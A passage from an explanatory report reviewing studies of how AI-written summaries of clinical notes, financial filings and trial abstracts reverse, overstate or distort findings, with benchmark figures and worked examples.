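A model can also reverse a finding that is already in writing. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 write discharge summaries from 100 emergency doctors' notes. Reviewers found statements that contradicted the original in 10% of the summaries, and they sorted these by topic rather than by polarity. The published examples still show that at least four of the ten errors were reversals:

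| Original note | GPT-4's summary |
|---|---|
| Negative result on an eye-movement test used to check dizzy patients for stroke | Positive |
| Abnormal pelvic CT scan | Normal |
| Painkiller ordered but not given | Given |
| Patient never smoked | Former smoker |

Three of the four turn a no into a yes, which Asgari and colleagues' definition of a negation error doesn't cover. A few other summaries left out a relevant negative, such as normal results on a blood test for heart damage. The reader then can't tell whether the result was normal or nobody did the test, although the omission doesn't reverse anything.

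Small models do worse on specialized reports. For *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (2025), Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues trained models on 1,900 German reports of a procedure that removes clots from the brain's arteries after a stroke. Radiologists then checked the four best models' summaries of 100 more reports. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the researchers had compressed them to save memory. The results are therefore weak evidence about the leading systems.

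Each model hallucinated in 23% to 25% of its summaries. The most common type of hallucination, with 51 cases, was naming the wrong side for the treated vessel. When the models gave a side, it was wrong or only partly right about a quarter of the time. Confusing left and right is similar to a polarity error because there are two options and the wrong one reads just as well.

The models also reversed some facts outright. One summary described a successful procedure as unsuccessful. In another case, the report described bleeding that stopped by itself during the procedure, and every model wrote that there had been no complications. The models may have learned "no complications" as a stock phrase, because the summaries they trained on were supposed to state whether there had been any, and an uneventful procedure is the simplest thing to report.

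### Why so few counts exist

Many evaluations have no category for a reversed yes or no. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked doctors whether an AI scribe's drafts contained accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations or biased language. A doctor who noticed a false denial would have to report it under one of those headings, and nobody could later separate it from the other errors there.

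*Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of AI summaries of health records. Half of them analyzed errors, but their definitions and methods varied widely. Only one formally assessed the risk to patients.

### MediEval's "truth inversions"

The benchmark *MediEval* (Qu and Färber, 2025) publishes a figure that could be mistaken for a reversal rate. Models read part of a real patient's hospital record and a statement, then decide whether the statement is medically true and whether the record supports it, which gives four possible labels.

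The Truth Inversion Rate measures how often a model labels a false statement as true and supported when the patient's record only appears to support it. Qu and Färber built these statements by wrongly combining items from separate true facts about a patient. For example, one record mentions both acid reflux and atenolol, a blood pressure drug, and the false statement presents atenolol as a treatment for reflux. The model doesn't write a summary in this test, and the errors don't involve a dropped "not".

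Qu and Färber trained 13 open models on the task and measured their rates:

| Truth Inversion Rate | Models |
|---|---|
| 15.3% | Mixtral-8x7B |
| 15.5% | Vicuna-13B |
| 15.8% | Llama-3.2-1B |
| 21.1% | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B |
| 25.6% | Med42-70B, ClinicalCamel-70B |
| 26.3% | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-4B, Meditron-70B |
| 31.1% | Qwen3-8B |
| 31.6% | Llama-3.2-3B |

A model that picked one of the four labels at random would score 25%, so seven of the 13 did no better than chance on this measure. Llama-3.3-70B was the most accurate model overall but had a higher rate than Llama-3.2-1B.

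The differences between models may not mean much, because some of the rates may be based on very few statements. The test set should contain around 900 statements of this kind, but eight of the 13 rates match 3, 4, 5 or 6 errors out of 19. That would be a strange coincidence if every model had been tested on all 900.

The benchmark also provides no usable rate for GPT-4o and GPT-5, which Qu and Färber tested without training them on the task. Neither model ever chose the label "false but supported", and the paper treats this as a rate of zero, but a model that never uses the correct label can still call a false statement true.

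### Errors in doctors' own notes

Doctors' notes contain errors too, and estimates of how many vary as much as they do for AI. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. Their own 450 AI-written notes averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omitted sentences. The AI notes appear to have fewer errors and about as many omissions, but different reviewers made the two counts.

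A much higher estimate for doctors comes from the same collection of mock consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the same team's study of scribes, compared 53 clinician-written notes with the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7. Missing facts made up more than half of all discrepancies, including minor ones. Neither estimate separates reversed polarity from other errors.

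Asgari and colleagues asked members of their own clinical team to write notes from transcripts, which provides the most direct comparison with the AI-written notes. Under the same checking process, the team's notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI-written ones but fewer omissions.

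## Do AI summaries of financial reports reverse the picture they give?

No published study appears to have counted how often AI summaries of financial reports reverse a statement. The closest evidence is a 2026 experiment in which AI-written summaries changed another model's assessment of a company's prospects in 25% to 32% of cases, but a summary can change an assessment without reversing anything in the report. Other studies found wrong signs in financial calculations and in answers to questions about company filings. The clearest examples come from small models.

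### Where company accounts invite a wrong sign

Accountants usually write negative numbers in parentheses, so a net loss of $30 million appears as (30). A model copying the digits can drop the parentheses, as can software that converts a table into plain text. If a company's net income went from (50) to (30), its loss shrank. Without the parentheses, the figures show a profit that fell from 50 to 30.

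Costs cause a similar problem. Some companies print them as positive numbers for the reader to subtract, while others print them as negative numbers, in parentheses. A cost that goes from (80) to (90) has therefore decreased arithmetically, although the company spent more. An increase in costs is also unfavorable, unlike an increase in revenue.

Financial reports also mix several comparisons. If profit grew by 5% when analysts had forecast 8%, it rose compared with last year but fell short of expectations. A summary that merges the two comparisons may report that profit fell. Growth rates can be misreported in a similar way. If revenue goes from 100 to 112 and then to 121, its growth slows from 12% to 8%, but revenue still rises, so a summary that says revenue fell reverses the direction.

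A percentage change can have the wrong sign even when every input is right. If a net loss narrows from $50 million to $30 million, net income rises by $20 million, from −$50 million to −$30 million. The usual formula for percentage change divides the change by the starting value, which gives 20 ÷ (−50) = −40%. The result is negative only because the starting value is negative.

| Net income ($ millions) | Change | Formula's result | What happened |
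|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to −30 | +20 | −40% | The loss narrowed |
| 50 to 30 | −20 | −40% | Profit fell |
| −30 to −50 | −20 | +67% | The loss widened |
| −50 to 30 | +80 | −160% | A loss became a profit |

The first two rows show the same percentage for opposite changes. "The loss fell by 40%" correctly describes the first row, but "net income fell by 40%" reverses the direction of the change. Dividing by the absolute value of the base gives +40%, which at least has the correct sign. Many companies avoid the problem by printing "not meaningful" instead of a percentage.

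### Wrong signs in calculations and answers

Small models do get signs wrong when they have to calculate a change themselves. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on up to 100 financial calculations each. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got 29 of 100 right and failed every quarter-to-quarter or year-to-year percentage change. In one problem, a figure fell 9.44%, from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion, but the model answered that it rose 6.83%. In another, the model reported a 30.42% fall as a 31.48% rise.

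A newer small model, Ministral 3 8B, got 72 right. When it got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign, for example turning −11.30 into 11.30. GPT-5 solved 49 of the 50 problems it received, and its one mistake was in an average. Wrong signs may therefore be rare when a strong model has the right inputs.

*FinChain* (2025), another benchmark of financial calculations, counts errors of sign or direction as a separate category. They make up 0% to 2% of cases, or at most four cases, for each of six models. Whether the printed example is an error depends on the convention for the order of subtraction. GPT-5-mini subtracted the original value from the new one and got about −0.123, but the answer key subtracts the new value from the original.

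Real filings are harder, because the model has to find the figures and match them to the right years. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,500 questions about filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and a third of the questions track one company over several years. In one example, a share of revenue fell from 70% in 2022 to 65% in 2023, but the model swapped the years, so its answer showed a rise. In another, a model invented the figures it needed to judge whether a company could pay its short-term bills and arrived at the opposite trend.

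"Trend hallucination" accounts for 8.43% of the errors on the multi-year questions. This isn't a reversal rate, because the category could also include invented trends and because an error type counted if any one of three LLM judges named it.

The judges marked an answer as incorrect if it contained a factual error or contradiction, which should include any reversal. GPT-5 with web search, the best system on the multi-year questions, answered 24% of them incorrectly even though it received the relevant passages. Human experts answered 1.6% incorrectly. If the judges were right, GPT-5 reversed a trend in at most 24% of its answers, and probably in far fewer, because a wrong amount or name would also make an answer incorrect.

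### What reviewers of financial summaries have recorded

Evaluations of the summaries themselves are less specific. In *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting* (2025), two practitioners compared 20 financial summaries from each of two AI models with the ones their colleagues used in practice. The reviewers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes put "main drivers" and "main detractors" in the same section. Drivers push a result up and detractors pull it down, so a reader could easily confuse them. One reviewer also found results attributed to the wrong region. These comments show where the direction of an effect could become unclear, but not how often that happens.

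Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY (2026) come closer to naming the error in *From Tokens to Semantics*, a study of how to detect hallucinations without a trusted source to check against. One of their tests uses summaries of invented texts about mergers, money-laundering cases and regulatory proceedings. The instructions for their LLM judge list "negation flip" as one of ten kinds of error, but the tests label each summary only as hallucinated or not. The texts also contain deliberately similar names and figures, so even a count by type would not show how often the error occurs in ordinary reports.

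No established news outlet appears to have documented an AI summary that reversed a company's results. *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors Have Reached External* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that a quarter of executives admit that AI errors in financial reporting have reached people outside the company. Those errors could be anything from a wrong date to a loss described as a profit.

### When a summary changes the decision

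Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, judged summaries by the conclusion a reader draws from them. They used documents from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US firms, for the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. These were 297 transcripts of earnings calls, where executives present the results and answer questions, and the section from each of 300 quarterly filings in which managers discuss the results.

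In the main test, GPT-5.4-mini reduced each document to 20 bullet points. The plain prompt contained instructions to keep the 20 most material facts and put one in each bullet. The summaries were 4% to 5% of the original length.

A second model, acting as the investor, then read either the full document or the summary. It estimated the probability that the company's shares would lose more than 5% over the next quarter ("bear"), gain more than 5% ("bull") or do neither ("neutral"). It read each text three times, and its decision was the label with the highest average probability. Lee and colleagues recorded a decision flip when the summary and the full document led to different labels.

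Some flips would occur without any summary, because the same model can give different answers when it rereads the same text. So the researchers also measured how often the decision changed when the model reread the full document.

| What the model read the second time | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| A plain summary | 31.5% flipped | 24.9% flipped |
| The full document again | 7.0% flipped | 5.7% flipped |

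These figures are averages for two investor models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini's decision changed for about 11% of filings on rereading, according to *Flippin’ heck* by the investment newsletter writer Klement (2026). Since the average was 7.0%, Claude's rate must have been about 3%. Yet plain summaries flipped Claude's decision for 29.9% of filings, nearly as often as Gemini's, so changes on rereading can't explain most of the effect.

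In a smaller test with summaries of 5 to 40 bullets, flips stayed well above the rereading rate even at 40 bullets.

### Missing context and different tilts

The flips seem to happen partly because summaries keep the main results and drop the details that qualify them. Lee and colleagues used a language model to split the filings into single facts and sort them into headline facts, context facts and boilerplate. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts affect how to read that signal, such as that the rise came from a one-time sale or fell short of the company's forecast. Context facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Their share fell less for earnings calls, which are shorter, so more of their content fits into 20 bullets.

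The researchers tested whether the missing context mattered by adding omitted facts back to the summaries that had flipped a decision and having the investor model read them again. For filings, adding context facts restored the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. For earnings calls, context facts restored it in 33% of cases, compared with 19% to 27% for the other facts.

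Restoring the context therefore helped more than adding other text of similar length, by about 20 percentage points for filings. But nearly two-thirds of the flips on filings persisted with the context restored, so something else must also contribute, such as which headline facts the summary kept. Lee and colleagues tested two remedies, a prompt that asks for context and a procedure that checks two models' summaries against the source. Both reduced the flips but did not eliminate them.

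The flips also depended on which model wrote the summary. Lee and colleagues compared four models and found that summaries by some tended to move decisions toward "bear" and summaries by others toward "bull". Summaries of the same document by any two of the models led to different decisions about a quarter of the time. For an investor who relies on one model, this tilt matters more than random flips because it doesn't average out across a portfolio.

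The researchers also tried plain summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. Their figures imply that the correlation between forecast and actual returns was about an eighth lower than with the full documents. They report only relative changes, so the absolute loss could be small. Still, the drop suggests that the summaries left out information useful for predicting returns and did not merely cause errors in two small models.

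### Why a decision flip is not a reversal

A summary can reverse a reader's decision even if every sentence in it is accurate. Suppose a company's revenue rose by 10%, entirely because of a contract that has since ended. A summary that mentions the rise but not the contract gets the direction right, but it could easily turn a reader's neutral judgment of the company into a favorable one.

A similar example comes from a call by the defense company Lockheed Martin. Management described Golden Dome, a planned US missile defense system, as an opportunity it could not yet quantify, and warned that older programs might bring further charges. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. Gemini's decision was "neutral" for the full transcript and "bull" for this summary. The summary overstated the opportunity, but it didn't report a gain as a loss or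 reverse the meaning of a statement.

The example also shows that a flip doesn't have to go from one extreme to the other. With three labels, a decision can change in six ways, and four of them start or end at "neutral". Lee and colleagues count all six together, so their definition doesn't support Klement's description of the flips as going "from buy to sell or sell to buy", which would be far more alarming. The investor models were also instructed to ignore the share price and valuation and to estimate only what the document implied, so they were not giving buy or sell recommendations.

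Many flips were probably close calls. On average, a plain summary of a filing shifted about 15 percentage points of probability from one label to another, compared with 5 points from rereading the filing. A shift of that size can make "bull" the top label for a filing that started at 45% "neutral" and 40% "bull", but it can't turn a confident "bear" into a confident "bull".

Conversely, a summary may reverse a statement without flipping the overall judgment. If one bullet out of 20 gives the wrong direction for sales in a minor region, the judgment will probably stay the same. The true reversal rate could therefore be higher or lower than the flip rate.

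Finally, all the readers were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how often human analysts would be misled. They might notice that a summary was missing the usual caveats and open the filing, or they might trust the summary and be misled more often than the models were. The results are most relevant to the automated systems many investment firms are now building, in which one model summarizes documents for another.

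### Could a reader spot a reversed financial claim?

A person who reads only the summary has to judge each claim without the source. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put models in that position in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, but with altered news instead of summaries. They collected Yahoo Finance items about listed companies from April to December 2025 and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one misleadingly, by reversing a direction, changing a number, exaggerating the tone or substituting a different cause. The final benchmark has 1,826 pairs of original and altered paragraphs, including 532 "directional flipping" items.

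GPT-4.1 wrote the directional flips, which had to reverse the outlook but keep the same events, companies and figures. "Stock X rose by 5%" might become "Stock X fell by 5%". Software rejected rewrites that were much shorter or longer than the original. A financial expert reviewed all the items, and a second expert checked a sample of 55 flips and passed 53. Two annotators also checked the items before the set was final. Each flip and its original are close to a minimal pair, although some flips change several phrases.

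Reversing the direction but keeping the figures can leave clues to the change. One rejected rewrite had the bank Barclays lowering its price target for the manufacturer 3M "from $164 to $170". A subtler clue survived in an item about the chipmaker Nvidia, whose shares were up more than 1,200% over three years in the original and down more than 1,200% in the rewrite. Such a fall is impossible, because a share can't lose more than 100% of its value.

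Models that judged whether a single paragraph was true, without seeing any other text, did little better than chance. The best of the 14 models tested was right 53.6% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 45.7%. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt raised the best score to 58.4%. These scores pool all four types of alteration, so they don't show whether flips were easier or harder to spot than the other types.

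Jiang, Liu and colleagues conclude that models tend to accept plausible text instead of doubting it. They may be right, but much of the task is impossible for any reader. No one can tell from the sentence "the stock dropped 6.5%" that the stock rose by 6.5%. The models' explanations also show misplaced suspicion. One model rejected a genuine item about Tesla because a forecast in it lacked an authoritative source. Another correctly rejected an altered item about the carmaker Nio, but partly because it assumed that the year was still 2023.

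The same models did far better when they were shown the original beside the altered version. GPT-5 Mini identified the type of alteration in 97.7% of pairs, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 did so in about 97%. They still misclassified a few flips. One model classified the Nvidia item as a change of numbers, although the percentages were the same and only the direction had changed. An Amazon item that turned "30% upside" into "30% downside" was classified as a change of cause, because the rewrite also altered the reason for the analysts' view.

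This result is encouraging for checking summaries against their sources, but the test was easier than that task. The models only had to name the type of change in a paragraph already identified as misleading, and the two versions were about the same length and differed in a few phrases. A 20-bullet summary shares little wording with a long filing, and the checker doesn't know in advance whether anything is wrong.

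Finding an error inside a full document is harder. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could find errors in financial documents, including growth claims that contradict a table elsewhere in the document. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 48% overall and 38% for errors that require financial reasoning. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do considerably better. People in finance also make mistakes. In a 2024 survey by the research firm Gartner, cited in the paper, 18% of practitioners made errors every day and 59% several times a month.

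## What happens when the source's own abstract overstates the result?

When an abstract overstates a result, an AI summary of it usually does too. In the main experiment on the subject, a favorable write-up of a failed trial raised language models' ratings of the treatment far more than it raised doctors' ratings. The favorable slant also carried over into the models' plain-language summaries. The error that a summary repeats is usually a null error, in which the abstract has already presented an unclear result as a benefit.

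### How "no clear difference" becomes "at least as effective"

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the abstract of a 2002 trial that compared two hormone drugs, fulvestrant and anastrozole, in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The primary outcome, the measure the researchers chose in advance as the main test of the treatment, was the time until the cancer progressed. It showed no clear difference between the drugs. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression in the two groups, was 0.92 for fulvestrant, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14, so the data fit anything from a 26% lower rate to a 14% higher one.

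The researchers nevertheless concluded that fulvestrant was "at least as effective" as anastrozole. That wording rules out fulvestrant being worse, but the interval doesn't. To support such a claim, researchers normally decide before the trial how much worse the new drug could be and still be an acceptable substitute, then check that the whole interval stays within that limit.

The same wording appears in other fields. *Study Design and Quality of Reporting of Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of trials on chronic hives, quotes researchers who found "no significant difference" between two antihistamines and then called one "at least as effective" as the other. In five of the review's 12 trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome, researchers claimed that the treatments were equivalent.

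Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, define spin as reporting that, whatever the motive, highlights a benefit despite a nonsignificant result or distracts readers from that result. They examined 616 trial reports published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clearly identified, nonsignificant primary outcome. The abstract's conclusions contained spin in 42 of the 72, or 58% (interval 46% to 70%), which is the source of the common claim that about 60% of such abstracts have spin. Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues (2013), in *"Spin" in wound care research*, give a higher count of 49 for spin anywhere in the abstract. In the full papers, 50% of the conclusions had spin, so a model that receives only the abstract may be working from the more slanted part.

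Spin is still common. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found it in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found it in 25 of 71 trials on myeloma, a blood cancer. The spin was usually optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging".

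Spin rarely reverses a finding. The kinds that Ajdovec and colleagues list mostly amount to null errors, omissions or overgeneralization.

### The effect on human readers

Spin influences doctors, though modestly. For *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron, Altman and colleagues recruited 300 clinicians with research experience. Half read a published cancer abstract with spin, and half read a version rewritten to remove it. The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The confidence interval for the 0.71-point difference runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

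The clinicians who read the abstracts with spin also rated the trials 0.59 points less rigorous. Some may have sensed a problem and still formed a better opinion of the treatment.

The effect on the public appears to be larger. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin*, showed people health news stories with and without spin and asked a similar question. Spin raised ratings by 1.7 points for stories about preclinical research and by 1.8 for stories about early trials in patients.

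### The same abstracts, rated by 22 models

Yun, Zhang and colleagues gave 22 language models the 30 pairs of abstracts from the 2014 trial. The original and rewritten abstracts in each pair differed in length by no more than 25 words, and labels such as "treatment A" replaced the drug names. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, included general models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and several models specialized in medicine.

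The models first had to say whether each abstract contained spin. They averaged 67% correct, when guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97% and GPT-4o Mini 85%, while a few models gave the same answer for every abstract. Medical training didn't help, since the specialized models averaged 63%.

The models then answered the same question about benefit as the clinicians. On average, they rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians. All 22 models shifted more than the clinicians did, including the six that had detected spin with more than 80% accuracy. Evidently, even models that could recognize spin when asked about it didn't allow for it when rating the treatment's benefit.

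The size of the shift doesn't show which of the two ratings is wrong. Part of the shift may come from the wording of the rewritten abstracts. The new conclusion for the breast cancer trial was that fulvestrant "was not more effective", a stronger claim than an interval reaching down to 0.74 supports. A model that takes each conclusion literally would give one version a high score and the other a low one.

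The two versions can also report different facts. One trial tested an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The printed passage with spin reports that the addition raised the detection rate from 11.4% to 14.4% among women with mildly abnormal test results. The rewritten passage gives the result for all the women, a nonsignificant rise from 19.9% to 21.8%. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 with spin and 3 without. Some of that difference is a reasonable response to different evidence. But clinicians who read pairs that differed in the same ways shifted their ratings far less, perhaps because they know that reports of failed trials often emphasize a favorable subgroup.

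### Measuring spin in plain-language summaries

To test whether spin survives summarization, Yun, Zhang and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite both versions of each abstract for a fifth grader. Three of the models then answered the same question about benefit, seeing only the simplified text. If simplification removed the spin, the two summaries in a pair should get similar ratings.

Summaries of abstracts with spin scored 2.47 points higher than summaries of abstracts without it when Claude 3.5 Sonnet read them, 3.59 points higher with GPT-4o Mini, and 4.32 points higher with OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model. These differences are close to those for the abstracts themselves.

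The figures don't show that the models added spin of their own, because a summarizer that preserved each abstract's message perfectly would also pass on the whole difference. Yun, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether models amplify spin. The scores depended more on which model read the summaries than on which model wrote them, so they partly reflect how readily the reading model gives high scores. No people rated the summaries, and parents or patients might react differently. Still, a text for a ten-year-old has little room for confidence intervals, so its readers are less likely than readers of the abstract to notice that the result was unclear.

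### Later tests

Yun, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 abstracts from orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and the effect was smaller. The models detected spin with an average accuracy of 60%, and rated benefit shifted by 1.99 points. For the plain-language summaries, it shifted by between 0.80 and 1.70 points. The researchers suspect the effect was smaller because GPT-4o, rather than human experts, rewrote the abstracts this time and may have left some of the spin in place. The original 30 abstracts may also have been unusually slanted, because the 2014 team chose ones that overstated the benefit in both the results and the conclusions.

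Models do better on a more factual question. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three OpenAI models could tell if 250 cancer trials had met their primary outcome. The best model, o1, was right for 92% of the trials when given only the abstract's conclusions and for 97% when given the title and the whole abstract. With the results available, it could usually identify a failed trial regardless of how the conclusions were worded. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, because a model can correctly identify that a trial missed its primary outcome and still rate the treatment too generously.

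When given only the conclusions, o1 classified ten failed trials as successes, but it did not do so when given the full abstract. In six of them, the conclusions didn't mention the primary outcome. One reported an improvement in a subgroup, and another listed improved and unimproved outcomes without indicating which was primary.

The last two had no spin. They clearly stated that the comparison treatment did better, but o1 apparently took the better treatment to be the one being tested. Anyone told that these trials had succeeded would believe that the tested treatment had done well when it had done worse, so these two mistakes are reversals. They came from losing track of the order of comparison, as in several of the MedEvidence examples.

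Other recent work tries to detect spin. An AI detector described in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (2025) was 95.8% accurate on 60 abstracts with known answers. Ajdovec and colleagues tested small open models on one part of the problem, deciding whether the outcome a paper reports matches the primary outcome its researchers had set. Three models voting together were right on 90% of the pairs of outcomes, but always answering "different" would have scored about 79%, because that share of the pairs didn't match.

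No published study appears to have repeated the rating experiment with models from 2026, so the 3.38-point shift may not describe current systems.

### Is it the summarizer's error?

A summary stating that fulvestrant is at least as effective as anastrozole matches the abstract's conclusion but overstates the trial's result. Whether this is the summarizer's mistake depends on the summary's purpose.

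One view is that a summarizer should report what the document claims, and that the authors are responsible for whether the claim is justified. A model that corrects its sources will sometimes correct them wrongly, and models on MedEvidence did worst at judging uncertain evidence, which is the skill they would need. Unannounced corrections would also make summaries harder to check, since a reader who found a mismatch with the source couldn't tell whether the model had deliberately corrected the claim or reversed it by mistake.

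The opposing view is that a summary should serve the reader, who usually wants to know whether the treatment works. The breast cancer abstract reports the hazard ratio and its interval, so a careful reader can see that the conclusion goes too far. A reader can't check this from a summary that keeps the conclusion but drops the numbers. The summary may also drop "the authors concluded" and so present one team's interpretation as fact.

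Some researchers already count it as a failure when a model repeats a source's error. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes an experiment that planted false advice in hospital discharge summaries, such as telling a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk. The researchers counted it against a model if it repeated the advice. Planted advice is a simpler case than spin, though, because a model can reject it using general medical knowledge. To recognize spin, a model has to compare a trial's conclusion with that trial's results.

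The most useful test is whether the text given to the model contained the result that undercuts the claim. The breast cancer abstract did, so its conclusion was inconsistent with its own results, and a summary that repeats only the conclusion misrepresents the abstract. That is an error even if the summarizer only has to be faithful to the source. When the text leaves out the primary outcome, as six of the conclusions that misled o1 did, no summarizer could recover it. The fault then lies with the authors, or with whoever gave the model only part of the paper. Either way, the summary can limit the damage by attributing the conclusion to the authors and either giving the primary result or noting that it is missing.

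Common ways of training and scoring summarizers discourage them from correcting an overstated abstract. *Less is More* (2026) notes that datasets of scientific papers commonly use the papers' own abstracts as reference summaries, although abstracts can omit harms or draw conclusions that are too strong. A model that reads the full paper and correctly reports an unclear result can therefore score lower for disagreeing with an abstract that overstates it. A model trained on the same data would learn to make the same omissions and overstatements.

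### Broader claims in the same direction

Models also exaggerate when the source doesn't. Peters and Chin-Yee had ten models summarize 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals, producing 4,900 summaries. They coded each text as broad if it contained at least one of their three signs of overgeneralization, and narrow otherwise. Summaries by six models were significantly more likely to be broad than the originals. The six were GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek. GPT-3.5 and three versions of Claude showed no significant difference.

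The division between the six and the four is less sharp than it sounds. ChatGPT-4.5 is among the six with a p-value of 0.047, but the paper sets a stricter threshold of 0.025 to allow for multiple comparisons, and applying it would leave five. ChatGPT-4.5's summaries of the medical abstracts were broad in 41% of cases, compared with 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is classed as showing no significant difference.

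The published counts can also be used to check whether the errors go mostly in one direction. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 were narrow and 20 were broad. The table shows how often the newer models changed each kind when simply asked for a summary.

| Model | Narrow abstracts made broad | Broad abstracts made narrow |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
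| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o clearly lean toward broader claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 14 changes in one direction and three in the other, but its two rates are nearly equal. The percentages in the last column are rough because there were only 20 broad abstracts. Asking for accuracy made the exaggeration worse in most of the models tested with that request.

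Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds ratio for a broad conclusion was 4.85, which the paper's abstract describes as "nearly five times more likely". That wording treats odds as probabilities, the misreading that Higgins and colleagues warn about. An odds ratio can be much larger than the corresponding ratio of probabilities. For LLaMA 3.3, the paper gives an odds ratio of 39 relative to the original abstracts, but the share of broad texts in the medical set rose from 20% to 89%, or about four and a half times. An AI summary that repeated "nearly five times more likely" would pass on the abstract's overstatement.

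None of these figures is a reversal rate. In one example, the original reported that after hip or knee replacement, patients on aspirin had significantly more blood clots within 90 days than patients on enoxaparin, another drug that prevents clots. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing them. The summary swaps the order of the drugs and describes preventing clots instead of having them, so the direction is still right. But it drops the 90-day limit and the past tense, which tied the result to this group of patients.

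A summary can make an abstract's spin worse by overgeneralizing. If an abstract wrongly concludes that a drug "was at least as effective" as another in one trial, a summary that changes "was" to "is" extends the mistake to patients in general.

One possible cause of exaggeration is that language models overrate how convincing general statements are. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions worded as general truths higher than either scientists or the public did. The paper suggests that this may explain the exaggeration that Peters and Chin-Yee measured, but it doesn't test the link.

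### When the question leans

The wording of the user's question can also affect the direction that a model reports. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, abstracts of the trials behind 368 Cochrane reviews. The questions came in 6,614 pairs. Each pair used the same abstracts but differed in framing, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the outcome reported in each answer as higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

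Answers to the positive and negative versions agreed on the direction 72.0% of the time. To see how much of the disagreement was chance, the researchers also asked the positive question twice, and those answers agreed 76.2% of the time. Framing therefore reduced agreement by about four percentage points, while answers disagreed in almost 24% of cases even when the question was identical. Framing had a larger effect in four-turn conversations in which the simulated patient kept pressing the same view, reducing agreement from 78.4% to 70.7%. Whether the question used technical or everyday language made no significant difference.

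The disagreement rates published in this study count "higher" against "uncertain" the same as "higher" against "lower", so they don't show how many disagreements are reversals. Some disagreements may also come from errors by the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It answered 67% of a set of MedEvidence questions correctly, and although that task is harder than labeling a single answer, nobody systematically checked its labels against human ones.

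A few of the paired questions also ask for different things. A model asked first for studies showing that a treatment is good and then for studies showing that it is harmful could correctly cite different trials each time. Agreement rates don't measure which way the answers moved. Testing the natural expectation that positively framed questions draw positive answers would require counting how often each framing produced "higher" and "lower" and comparing those counts with the trials' findings.

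## Do language models process the word "not" reliably?

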